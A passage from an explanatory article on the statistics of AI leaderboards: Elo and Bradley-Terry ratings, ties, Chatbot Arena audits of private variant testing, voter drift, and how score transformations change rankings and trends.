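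Elo's rule gives recent results more influence, which suits chess players because recent games are better evidence of their current strength. A dated version of an AI system has the same weights in June as in January, so its January votes are just as useful as its June votes, but the rule still discounts them. Against equally rated opponents whose ratings stay fixed, a vote loses half its influence after about 15 more votes if K is 32, and after about 120 if K is 4. Even with K at 4, the rating of a system with 5,000 votes would mostly reflect the last few hundred.

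According to *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, by Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, the batch fit converges on the true strengths if they are fixed but does not adapt when they change, while the online rule adapts but never converges. The state-space models described earlier offer a compromise for a service that its developer keeps updating. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit of Chatbot Arena by Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), reports that the site used Elo's rule at first and later switched to Bradley-Terry.

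### Reading the scale

The 400 in the formula is a convention from chess. It makes a 400-point lead correspond to odds of ten to one, so one logit is 400/ln(10), or about 174 points.

| Lead in points | Lead in logits | Expected score of the leader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| 174 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 200 | 1.15 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 2.30 | 0.91 |

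Angelopoulos and colleagues write the curve with the natural exponential and say they convert coefficients to ratings by multiplying by 400 and adding 1000. That gives the chess scale only if the regression used powers of ten. With the natural exponential, the multiplier should be 174, and using 400 would make every rating difference 2.3 times too large.

A tie counts as half a win, so an expected score of 0.64 is also different from a 64% chance of winning. If 30% of votes are ties, a model with that expected score wins 49% of votes and loses 21%.

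Small rating leads are unreliable without many votes. For a system facing opponents of similar strength whose ratings are already well known, the standard error is about 347/√n points after n votes, assuming no ties. It is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000. Arena's policy of April 2026 requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists a system, and at that minimum the 95% interval is about ±22 points. Because of this uncertainty, Arena now publishes a "rank spread" next to each system's rank, showing the best and worst positions consistent with the intervals.

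Ratings have no ceiling like the 100% limit on a benchmark. As systems improve, the site can pair them with stronger opponents, so win rates stay in the middle range where votes are most informative. But if a system wins every vote, its best-fitting rating is infinite, just as the logit of a perfect score is. Singh and colleagues cite a 1957 result showing that the fit also has no finite solution if every system in one group always beats every system in another. A small penalty on large ratings makes the solution finite, but the size of the penalty then partly determines how far ahead the winning system or group is rated.

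Easy prompts can still hide differences between strong systems. Suppose the better of two systems wins three quarters of the votes on hard prompts, while both answer easy prompts perfectly and every vote on those is a tie. The better system's lead is 191 points if all the prompts are hard, 147 if a fifth are easy, and 89 if half are easy. Arena ratings have no upper limit, but a prompt that both systems answer perfectly provides no more information about the difference between them than a saturated benchmark question does.

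### What ties mean

Arena's half-win rule treats a tie as evidence that two systems are equally strong. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three sets of arena votes, covering text, search and images, in which 30–40% of the votes were draws. The researchers went through the votes in date order, predicting each one from the current ratings and then updating the ratings. When they skipped the updates after draws, predictions became more accurate for all four rating systems, by an average of 3.0% for Elo and 1.1% for Bradley-Terry (relative gains, with draws still counted in the accuracy). Leaving out the same number of votes at random did not help.

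They then asked GPT-4.1 to grade 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. A small rating gap hardly predicted a draw. Tang and colleagues conclude that draws are better evidence about the prompt than about the systems.

The evidence about prompts is more persuasive than the evidence about rating gaps. In a standard model of ties, which Davidson proposed in 1970, the chance of a tie between systems d logits apart is

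ν / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + ν)

where ν sets how common ties are. If ν is 1, equally strong systems tie 33% of the time, and systems 200 points apart tie 30% of the time. Even if the model is right, then, closeness should have only a weak effect on draws. In the tenth of votes with the largest rating gaps, Tang and colleagues found that draws were between 4% and 11% less likely, which is about what the formula predicts for a gap of that size.

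Another weakness of the formula is that it uses the same ν for every pair of systems. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) fitted Davidson's model and an older one by Rao and Kupper to Chatbot Arena votes, and both had errors of more than 10% on ties. When they let the frequency of ties vary with the two systems involved, the errors fell about a hundredfold.

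The tie rule affects the size of the leads more than the order of the systems. Suppose 35% of votes are ties and the stronger system wins two thirds of the rest. Its lead is 76 points if ties count as half-wins and 120 points if the analyst drops them. Both figures are valid, but the first measures how the systems compare over all the prompts people bring, and the second measures how they compare when people notice a difference. If the analyst switched rules halfway through a trend, the trend would show a jump unrelated to any change in AI capability.

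### One strength, many voters

The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that each system has one strength, whoever its opponent is. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, then A must have an expected score of 0.76 against C. Real systems may not fit this assumption, for instance if C is unusually good at the kind of prompt A is weak on. The model further assumes a logistic curve. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, the logistic curve predicts that C will beat A in 1.2% of votes, while a normal curve predicts 0.5%. The two curves are hard to tell apart in closer contests.

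If these assumptions hold, the choice of opponents affects only the precision of a system's rating, but if they fail, it can also change the rating itself. Singh and colleagues found large differences in how often systems appeared. A single Google or OpenAI system took part in up to 34% of a day's votes, while the highest daily figure for the small developer Reka was 3.3%. Arena says it reweights the votes so that sampling rates do not bias the scores. Reweighting can correct for some pairs appearing more often than others, but it can't supply votes for pairs that never met.

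Arena adjusts for some other influences by adding terms to the regression. With style control, the chance of a win depends on differences in both strength and features such as answer length, so a system gets less credit for wins that its style explains. This makes sense if voters like long answers for their own sake, but if they like the extra useful information in those answers, the correction removes part of what the analyst wants to measure.

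Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes another use of the technique. In May 2026 the site began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into contests between two systems. Voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured systems from the developer whose system had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each bias. The new votes also came from longer and harder prompts and included no ties, and both differences could widen the measured gaps between systems.

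Liu and colleagues allow for differences between voters by giving each one a slope, like the slope of a test question. A voter with a steep slope consistently picks the stronger system, one with a slope of zero votes at random, and one with a negative slope tends to pick the weaker system. In their simulations with unreliable voters, this cut the inconsistency in the ratings to 30% of its level under Elo's rule. However, the method needs many votes per person, and the log that Chen and colleagues used averages fewer than four for each of its 491,867 voter identifiers, too few to estimate most voters' slopes reliably. A steep slope also shows only that a voter agrees with the majority, so an expert who notices errors that most people miss could get a low one.

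### Comparing ratings from different years

Only the differences between ratings have meaning, as with abilities fitted to benchmark scores, so the analyst has to fix one rating. Chen and colleagues set one version of GPT-4 (gpt-4-0613) at 1000. On that scale, the average rating of the systems in each month's votes rose from 823 in May 2023 to 1067 in August 2024. A system drawn at random from the later month would have an expected score of about 78% against one from the earlier month.

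Many of those systems were never matched directly, so the ratings compare them through chains of shared opponents, much as GPT-4 linked two benchmarks in the earlier example. This works only if voters used similar criteria in every matchup along the chain.

Singh and colleagues report that the share of non-English prompts rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, and that Russian alone went from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. Mathematics, coding and longer conversations also became more common. A system retired in 2023 keeps a rating based on the prompts of 2023, while a system that took part throughout has a rating averaged over all these conditions. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 systems had almost stopped appearing, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired.

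A simulation with four systems, two types of task and 2,000 votes showed the effect. The first half of the votes came mostly from one task and the second half mostly from the other. System B beat system D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% of the time on the second. When D stayed to the end, its later wins counted towards its rating. When D was retired halfway, D and A ranked lower and B and C ranked higher, although every system's ability on each task was the same in both cases.

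The simulation shows that retiring systems can distort a ranking, but it doesn't measure how large the distortion is on the real site. The simulated systems had extreme strengths and weaknesses, and the mix of tasks changed greatly between the two halves. The ranking that Singh and colleagues treat as correct also depends on the mix of tasks, so a different mix would have produced a different "correct" ranking.

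A second simulation used seven systems with known strengths. When any two systems could be paired, ratings from 2,000 votes put all seven in the right order. When pairings were restricted so that the chains of comparisons between systems were thin or missing, four of the seven were ranked in the wrong places. An arena can reduce both problems by keeping a few old systems in regular use. They would provide direct comparisons between systems from different years and would also be tested on new prompts.

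### Private testing

Developers can test unreleased systems on the arena under false names. Singh and colleagues found 27 such variants from Meta in the run-up to its 2025 release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google. A developer that tests many variants and releases the best one tends to get a rating that is partly due to luck. Singh and colleagues simulated how large this advantage could be, but their paper gives it as about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary of findings and about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text.

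The researchers also ran a test on the site itself, entering two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a system from Cohere, where several of them work. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other systems ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger system scored 1059 and 1097, with nine systems between them.

Arena disputed much of this in a published reply. It correctly pointed out that the intervals for the identical copies overlap. The 17-point gap between them is only about 1.1 standard errors, compared with about 2.2 for the gap between the two different variants. Arena also objected that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread of their simulated variants arbitrarily, and that this choice determined the size of the gain. Arena estimates that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each adds about 11 points, and that this advantage disappears as new votes arrive.

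Arena's figure is easy to check. The highest-rated of 50 equally strong variants will, on average, score 2.25 standard errors above its true rating. With 3,000 votes each and the usual share of ties, a standard error is about 5 points, so the gain from luck is about 11 points. With 1,000 votes each, it would be about 20. How quickly this gain disappears depends on whether the old votes stay in the fit. If they do, a variant with 3,000 old votes would still have 60% of its gain, or about 7 points, after 2,000 new votes.

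The two sides are partly measuring different things. Arena estimated only the effect of luck, whereas the variants in the simulation by Singh and colleagues differed in strength. A developer that picks the variant voters actually prefer keeps its advantage no matter how many votes are cast. Arena considers this a proper use of the benchmark, since it helps developers find their best systems. That is reasonable if the aim is to please the site's visitors, but less reassuring if the rating is used to measure capability, because the chosen variant may simply have a more agreeable style.

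Singh and colleagues also trained three versions of a small system on different mixtures of data. As the share of arena data increased from 0% to 70%, the win rate against a rival system on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena replied that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the gain on the real site is unknown. The experiment still shows that performance on arena-style prompts can improve a lot with no gain in academic knowledge.

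On fairness, Arena said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many variants as capacity allowed. The programmer Simon Willison complained that Arena's first response ignored the main point, that developers could try dozens of variants and leave the weaker results unpublished. Arena has since changed some of its rules. From May 2025, if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena, as the company was then called, marked the score as provisional until it had received 2,000 fresh votes. The April 2026 policy applies a "preliminary" label to any system tested anonymously before its release. Developers may still test several variants and see the results privately.

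If private testing becomes more common over time, or is most common among the leading developers, the frontier will appear to rise faster than it did. A gain of 11 points is small compared with the rise of about 245 points in the average rating between May 2023 and August 2024, but it is large enough to change the order of two closely rated models.

### When voters become harder to please

People who use better systems may come to expect more. To test this, Chen and colleagues (November 2026) kept only votes between "frozen" systems, meaning dated versions and systems with fixed public weights. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs. They then estimated how the votes on each pair changed from month to month, so that differences in quality between pairs could not affect the result.

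For a given pair of systems, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. It rose in all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. From January to August 2024, the share rose by about 14 points, but the stronger system's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend, with a 95% interval of ±1.9 points for the whole period.

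Controlling for language, subject and seven measures of difficulty reduced the monthly rise only to 1.63 points, and it was still 1.30 points on easy, single-question English prompts, so harder prompts seem to explain only part of it. The rise also appeared when Chen and colleagues followed individual voters over time (1.90 points a month). People who started voting later were harsher from their first vote. But the log does not contain the prompts, so the controls may miss some changes in what people asked. The voter identifiers are based on network addresses, so one may cover several people. The rise could also reflect closer reading rather than higher standards, since either would make a voter reject more answers.

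This makes the "both are bad" share a poor measure of progress. Over all votes, it was 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, even though systems had become much better, because voters had also become much stricter. Chen and colleagues show that an arena can correct for stricter voting. For each of 18 frozen systems, they estimated the monthly drift from pairs that did not include that system, then subtracted it from the system's own results. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

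Ratings are safer than rejection rates because they depend on which answer people prefer, but the half-win rule still leaves them exposed to some of the drift. Suppose the stronger system wins 66.5% of the votes that pick a winner, and the share of such votes falls from 70% to 56% because more people reject both answers. Its measured lead shrinks from 82 points to 65, although people's preferences between the two answers are the same. Chen and colleagues report that ratings based only on votes with a winner have a correlation of 0.999 with ratings that count the rest as half-wins. This suggests that the two methods rank systems in much the same order, but the correlation would be just as high if one method made every gap a third smaller.

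The effect on the site-wide trend is probably modest, because the total share of "both are bad" votes hardly changed, but it matters more for anyone tracking the gap between two particular old systems. Comparisons between 2023 and 2024 also need extra caution, because the stronger system's share of decisive votes fell by as much as 9.4 points during the first months of the data, when there were few votes and few systems. From December 2023 on, it was still 4 to 6 points below its starting level. The finding of stable preferences applies only to 2024.

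### Other scores called Elo

Some published "Elo" ratings are computed from benchmark scores instead of votes. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026) compares 288 systems this way, using 452 benchmarks. Each pair of systems with scores on the same benchmark plays a match, which the higher-scoring system wins. Elo's rule then updates both ratings, with a larger K for benchmarks that are widely used, still attract new systems and still distinguish the top systems. The procedure runs through all the matches 20 times.

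Comparing scores head-to-head helps when they are skewed, because each match depends only on which score is higher. The logit, the logarithm and every other order-preserving transformation therefore give the same match results, and there is no need to choose a ceiling or clip perfect scores.

Converting scores to wins and losses discards the margins, so the rating measures only how consistently one system outscores another. Suppose A scores 90.1% and B scores 90.0% on each of ten benchmarks. A wins all ten matches, which would make its lead infinite in a Bradley-Terry fit, although the difference in logits is 0.01. Or suppose A is one percentage point ahead on six benchmarks and B is thirty points ahead on the other four. A still gets a lead of about 70 Elo points.

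These matches are not independent either. One lucky benchmark score can win a system dozens of matches at once, so a margin of error based on the number of matches would be far too small. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Swiss Round*, also reduce benchmark scores to wins and losses, but they rank systems by expected wins in a simulated tournament and do not call the result Elo. They see discarding the margins as a benefit because nobody has to decide whether ten points in mathematics are worth more than five in coding. The method still makes that decision by counting each lead as one win.

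Hudson's final scores differ even more from chess ratings. For each type of work, he rescales the ratings so that the average system has 50 and the standard deviation is 10, then averages the results across types of work to get a score for each area of banking. He still calls these averages Elo. A 10-point lead means an expected score of 0.514 on the chess scale, but on Hudson's scale it is a full standard deviation, which would move an average system into roughly the top sixth of the field, and it does not correspond to a fixed chance of winning. Like other scales based on the sample of systems, Hudson's also does not show progress that all the systems share, and its unit changes when systems join.

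## Testing whether a ranking depends on the score assumptions

Suppose systems A and B take the same two benchmarks, each with 200 questions. A scores 98% on the first and 50% on the second, and B scores 90% and 60%. The table compares them in seven ways.

| Method | A | B | Ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average percentage | 74 | 75 | B |
| Average logarithm, ln(percentage + 1) | 4.26 | 4.31 | B |
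| Average arcsine square root | 1.11 | 1.07 | A |
| Average probit | 1.03 | 0.77 | A |
| Average logit | 1.95 | 1.30 | A |
| Benchmarks won | 1 | 1 | tie |
| Logit difference weighted by precision | – | – | B, by 0.16 |

A leads by 8 percentage points on the first benchmark and B leads by 10 on the second, so B has the higher average percentage. The logit stretches differences near 100%, so A's lead becomes 1.695 and B's becomes 0.405, which puts A ahead. The probit and the arcsine stretch the top of the scale less, but still enough to put A ahead. The logarithm compresses the top of the scale, which puts B ahead. Counting benchmark wins ignores the margins and gives a tie, since each wins one.

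The last method also uses logits but gives more weight to the difference with less random error. A scored 98% with only four wrong answers, and two more or two fewer would have changed its logit from 3.9 to 3.5 or 4.6.

1. Add the sampling variances of the two systems' logits, treating their errors as independent. The difference has a variance of 0.311 on the first benchmark and 0.041 on the second.
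2. Weight each difference by one divided by its variance, which gives 3.22 and 24.49.
3. Take the weighted average: (3.22 × 1.695 − 24.49 × 0.405)/27.71 = −0.16.
4. Find its standard error, 1/√27.71 = 0.19.

B is therefore ahead by 0.16, which is less than one standard error. This last method assumes that the true difference in ability between A and B is the same on both benchmarks, and that the benchmarks disagree only by chance. That is hard to believe here, because the two differences are 2.1 logits apart, or 3.5 standard errors. A random-effects model, which lets the true difference vary between benchmarks, weights the two benchmarks nearly equally and puts A ahead again by 0.58, with a standard error of 1.05.

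### When the order is safe

If one system outscores another on every benchmark, it will have the higher plain average after any order-preserving transformation, even if the analyst transforms each benchmark differently. It will also get the higher ability estimate from a model that fits rising S-curves, provided that both systems took the same benchmarks.

Missing scores remove this protection. Suppose system C scores 95% on an easy benchmark and system D scores 30% on a hard one, and neither took the other's benchmark. System E took both, scoring 90% on the easy one and 20% on the hard one. In logits, C leads E by 0.75 and D leads E by 0.54, so C ranks above D. If ability instead rises linearly with the score, at the same rate on both benchmarks, C leads E by 5 points and D leads E by 10, so D ranks above C. The scores are consistent with a single ability under either assumption, so the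 order depends only on which curve is assumed. Comparisons like this are common in AI data because most systems have scores on only a small share of benchmarks.

### Checking a ranking

An analyst can change one assumption at a time, refit everything and see which pairs of systems swap places.

1. Refit with percentages, logits and probits, or with an S-curve and a clipped line. Vary the treatment of errors too. S-curves with a slope of 1, fitted to the percentages of A and B by least squares, put B ahead by about 0.3. Straight lines fitted to the logits assume the same curve but put A ahead by 0.64.
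2. Move the limits. Try several clipping values, to which Tim H found the new ECI sensitive, and several floors and ceilings. If the second benchmark has two options per question, A's 50% is what guessing would earn, and a guess-corrected logit puts B infinitely far ahead.
3. Leave out each benchmark in turn, then each group of similar benchmarks.
4. Hide some scores, predict them under each set of assumptions, and discard the assumptions that predict clearly worse.
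5. Under each remaining set, calculate the probability that each system is ahead, using bootstrap samples or draws from a Bayesian model.

The fourth check narrows the choice only a little. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's comparison, described earlier, the logarithm predicted hidden scores clearly worse than the logit did, so its result in favour of B deserves little weight. Raw percentages also favour B, and they predicted hidden scores only slightly worse than the logit did.

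The fifth check gives probabilities instead of only an order, but each probability covers only the uncertainty within one analysis. When only sampling error is counted, A has a 36% chance of being ahead on average percentage, a 99% chance on average logit and a 20% chance on the precision-weighted difference. Averaging these probabilities would hide that each uses a different definition of being ahead, so it is better to publish all three and call the order unresolved.

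Frontier models often have similar scores. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports an ECI of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. If each value had a 90% interval four points wide and the errors were independent, Astra would have about an 88% probability of being ahead. In *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October 2026, Mantell and Stewart put Fable 5.1 at 166, level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon, while Astra shared first place with Claude Opus 5.5. Fable's value differs by two points between the two reports, as much as Astra's lead in Lee's report.

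Ho and colleagues ran several of these checks. When they included systems with fewer scores, the results were similar overall, but there were more outliers whose estimated abilities looked implausibly high or low.

They also looked for signs that developers had tuned their systems to popular tests. They compared two groups of benchmarks created since 2024: nine on which at least one of eight major developers had published results, and ten on which none had. Estimated abilities averaged 0.12 units higher on the first group, or about two and a half months of progress at the paper's rate. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps of similar size (the average p-value was 0.22), so the evidence for tuning is weak. Tuning would also change rankings only if some developers did it more than others, and an average over all systems gives little evidence of that.

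### How far ranking methods agree

*Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) compared 72 ranking methods on 20 systems. Each system answered every question 80 times, across four mathematics contests of 30 questions each. The methods included simple averages, Bradley-Terry and Elo ratings, item response models, voting rules and PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages.

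The reference order ran by average accuracy over all 80 attempts. Hariri and colleagues measured agreement with it using Kendall's tau, which is roughly the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Twenty systems form 190 pairs, so a tau of 0.95 means about five pairs are reversed. In the table, the first three result columns use all 80 attempts, and the last uses one attempt per question.

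| Contest | Average tau | Lowest tau | Methods with the same order as the reference | Best tau from one attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 0.941 | 0.682 | 20 | 0.779 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.934 | 0.771 | 19 | 0.798 |
| HMMT 2025 | 0.950 | 0.758 | 34 | 0.790 |
| BrUMO 2025 | 0.954 | 0.789 | 26 | 0.858 |
| All four | 0.962 | 0.748 | 22 | 0.865 |

On a single contest with all 80 attempts, the typical method reversed between four and six pairs. With one attempt, even the best method reversed between 13 and 21. The luck of a single run therefore mattered more than the choice among most methods. A few voting rules and some averages that weight questions by difficulty were exceptions, and the worst of these reversed about 30 pairs.

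Some of this agreement follows from the design, because every system answered every question and many methods must give the same order on such data. If a system "beats" another on each question that it gets right and the other gets wrong, its wins minus its losses equal the difference in their total right answers. Ranking by head-to-head wins, with ties as half-wins, is therefore the same as ranking by accuracy. The Rasch model also gives this ranking, because the order of its ability estimates depends only on each system's total right answers. B has 300 right answers to A's 296, so a Rasch fit that treats the questions within each benchmark as equally hard puts B ahead by 0.07 logits.

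An index built from published scores has no such guarantee, because it combines different subjects and is missing most of the scores in its table. I think the figures of around 0.95 are close to the best case.

A ranking method can be very consistent while rewarding something other than accuracy. In the study by Hariri and colleagues, Nanson's voting rule gave the most repeatable order on the pooled contests, with an average tau of 0.892 between its single-attempt rankings and its own full ranking, but its single-attempt agreement with average accuracy was only 0.807. Prior information can also make a ranking steadier while biasing it. The researchers added one extra run as prior information, in which each system always chose its most probable next piece of text. This gave the best single-attempt rankings on three of the four contests, but on the pooled data it reduced agreement with the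 reference from 0.865 to 0.786.

### Benchmark indices and arena ratings

A rank correlation is a natural way to compare a benchmark index with arena ratings, because stretching either scale leaves it unchanged. But it can make the two rankings seem to agree more than they do. Suppose ten systems date from 2023 and ten from 2025. Both rankings place every newer system above every older one, but within each year the two orders are unrelated. The expected Spearman correlation (the ordinary correlation between ranks) is then 0.75.

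The same caution applies to agreement between benchmarks. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median Spearman correlation of 0.73, with 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories. Epoch AI warns that sparse data from a wide range of dates raise these correlations, because systems released years apart differ on almost any task. A comparison between an index and an arena should therefore also report the correlation among systems released within a few months of each other.

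The leaders in one set of arena votes overlap with those of a benchmark index. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, analysed about 89,000 votes on 52 systems. Their top five were Grok 4, o3 and three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Grok 4 and o3 are also near the top of Ho and colleagues' list, tied behind GPT-5. This overlap is reassuring but weak evidence, since most reasonable measures would place those two systems well above those of 2023.

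Moondra and colleagues argue that a single arena ranking is misleading. They report that opposing votes on the same pair of systems cancel 72% of the votes that pick a winner (they put it at nearly two thirds in their summary). But voters who all had the same tendencies would also produce this figure whenever the systems were fairly close. If the stronger system wins a share q of the votes that pick a winner, a share of 2(1 − q) cancels. A lead of 100 Elo points means q is 0.64, which gives 72%.

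They also call the top 50 systems statistically indistinguishable, because only about 50 points separate first place from fiftieth. They convert that gap to a 53% chance of winning, but on the chess scale it is 57%. A small lead can still be reliable. With 3,000 votes for each system, the standard error of the difference would be about 9 points.

Their evidence on language is stronger. When they fitted separate rankings to votes in different language families, the five leaders moved by an average of 5 to 14 places, and Grok 4 came last in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hebrew. Grouping votes by language also produced more decisive ratings than grouping them at random. Some of the movement is probably noise, because the analysis includes groups with as few as 50 votes, too few to rank 52 systems. Even so, an index built from English-language benchmarks could match English-speaking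 voters' preferences but be a poor guide for speakers of other languages.

One proposal is to publish several rankings instead of one. A vote counts as covered if at least one ranking predicted it closely. Five rankings covered 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for the single global ranking. This test is too easy to pass, because two rankings in exactly opposite orders, each with large gaps between systems, would cover every vote that picked a winner.

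If an index and an arena rank systems differently, an analyst can repeat the comparison on matching material, for example by ranking systems on mathematics benchmarks and on votes about mathematics prompts. Better agreement there would suggest that the original rankings differed because they covered different tasks. If the disagreement remains, voters may be rewarding style, or one of the ratings may be noisy. Style is a plausible explanation because, in the experiment by Singh and colleagues described earlier, training on arena data greatly improved results on arena-style prompts without improving MMLU scores.

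### Different strengths or the wrong curve

If one ability explains all the scores and every benchmark's expected score rises with it, the more able system should lead on every benchmark, apart from random error. Order-preserving transformations of the scores cannot create or remove exceptions. A leads by 3.4 standard errors on the first benchmark and B leads by 2.0 on the second, so both leads are probably real. This is evidence that the systems have different strengths, on any such scale. The choice of scale matters only when combining the results into an overall ranking.

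For example, GPT-6 Astra currently leads Claude Fable 5.1 on the general ECI, but Fable leads by 167 to 164 on Epoch's software-engineering index, according to Lee. Astra also set a record of 170 on the mathematics index. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that these indices keep the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimate only the systems' abilities from one field's benchmarks. Both fields use the same curve, so the reversal comes from the choice of benchmarks or from noise. Noise could be considerable, because a system needs only two benchmarks in a field to get a score.

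A general index has to settle such conflicts. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that specialised systems may receive low ECI scores even if they are very capable in their own field, and that harder benchmarks are more informative about general capability. Under the fitted curves, harder benchmarks are more informative about frontier systems only because their difficulty is closer to those systems' capability.

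The errors of a fitted model can also help separate the two explanations. If the curve has the wrong shape, systems with the same predicted score should miss it in the same direction. If systems have different strengths, the direction should depend on the developer or the type of task. Ho and colleagues found the second pattern. The errors for Claude systems on code and photographs, described earlier, were reversed for Google's systems. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini systems scored higher than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on code and Google DeepMind more on tasks involving images.

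Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for such patterns in all the ECI data at once. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation, then a second sum uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The first component had only positive weights and accounted for about half the variation. The second was only borderline significant compared with random data. It gave positive weights to benchmarks of computer use and long office tasks, and negative weights to tests of video, visual physics and very hard mathematics. The five systems with the highest scores on this component were all Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

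Before the analysis, Epoch filled in missing scores using the five most similar systems. If those systems often came from the same developer, this step could have exaggerated the resemblance within each family. Epoch first applied a logit transformation, which makes a simple ceiling effect less likely.

A dominant first component does not require a single underlying ability. Epoch points out that developers may be working separately on many unrelated skills because customers want all of them, which would produce much the same benchmark scores. If one ability drives all the scores, the top-ranked system should probably also lead on a new kind of task, but the ranking is a much weaker guide to choosing a system for that task if developers have improved each skill separately.

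*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* argues that the first component has recently become less dominant. It analysed scores from 39 systems and 14 benchmarks, and compared periods using the four benchmarks with the best coverage (MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval, a coding test).

| Period | Systems with all four scores | Share of variation in the first component |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
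| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

The last figure is weak evidence, because four unrelated benchmarks taken by four systems would produce a first component that explains about 60% of the variance by chance. The paper acknowledges that four systems are too few to confirm a second factor. When it added systems one at a time in order of release, the first component's share stayed above 90% and ended at 93%. But that analysis mixes old and new systems, and general progress raises all the correlations. The most useful result comes from removing each benchmark's time trend first. For 19 systems with scores on five benchmarks, this lowers the first component's share from 90% to 77%, which means much of the shared variation remains among systems of similar age.

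The paper also removes the first component and examines the correlations between the remaining scores. Seven of the ten are negative, with an average of −0.24, which the paper interprets as specialisation that general ability had obscured. However, the first component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so removing it makes each system's remaining scores sum to nearly zero. Five quantities with equal variance that sum to zero must have an average correlation of −0.25, whatever the systems are good at.

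GSM8K remains positively correlated with HumanEval, and MATH with GPQA Diamond. The paper interprets the first pair as procedural execution and the second as reasoning, but the second pair is also harder, and difficulty alone can produce such a split. Suppose one ability determines every score, and an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and a hard one a difficulty of 4, both with a slope of 1. As ability rises from 0 to 2, the easy score gains 38 points and the hard one gains 10. From 2 to 4, these gains are reversed. An analysis that assumes scores rise linearly with ability would find two abilities. The paper uses percentages, and Kearns's results, described earlier, also suggest that the number of factors depends on the scale. Repeating the analysis with logits would help to show whether the two pairs need different skills.

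Human results are the clearest evidence against a single order. The four-ability version of the ECI discussed earlier includes nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. Skilled generalists score 22% on GPQA Diamond, slightly below chance, while the best AI system scores about 95%. Yet most people solve nearly all of the abstract visual puzzles that many systems fail. No transformation of the scores can put people and systems in the same order on both tests.

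The four-ability model gives each benchmark four positive weights, so a strength in one ability can make up for a weakness in another. The fitted abilities correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long agentic tasks, and older question-answering tests. The model predicted held-out scores much better than the one-ability version, improving the log-likelihood by about 1,000 ± 33. But the data include people, whose strengths differ most from those of AI systems, so the improvement does not show that four abilities are needed to rank AI systems alone.

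Estimating the extra abilities also requires more data than the researchers had. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, about six for each test taker, and without further assumptions repeated runs produced different sets of abilities. The researchers therefore assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that each new release in a model family is likely to improve on the last. All ten runs then found the same four abilities, but four of them placed the human groups much lower on agent tasks than the other six did. Whether the best systems appear to have overtaken skilled people at those tasks therefore depends partly on which runs are used.

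## Testing whether a trend depends on the score assumptions

Changing the scale of a single benchmark can change the trend but not the ranking. Suppose the best systems of four successive years score 20%, 50%, 80% and 95% on the same test. The table shows the yearly gains on eight scales.

| Scale | First gain | Second gain | Third gain | Apparent trend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Percentage points | 30 | 30 | 15 | slows at the end |
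| Complementary log-log | 1.13 | 0.84 | 0.62 | slows throughout |
| Logit, guessing floor of 10% | 1.86 | 1.48 | 1.58 | slows, then steadies |
| Probit | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.80 | nearly steady |
| Logit | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.56 | nearly steady |
| Logit, ceiling of 97% | 1.41 | 1.49 | 2.31 | speeds up at the end |
| Log-log | 0.84 | 1.13 | 1.47 | speeds up throughout |
| Odds, p/(1 − p) | 0.75 | 3 | 15 | explodes |

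The two log-log scales come from lopsided S-curves. The log-log formula, −ln(−ln(p)), suits a benchmark where the last few points are very hard to gain. The complementary version, ln(−ln(1 − p)), suits one where scores rise slowly at first and then approach 100% quickly.

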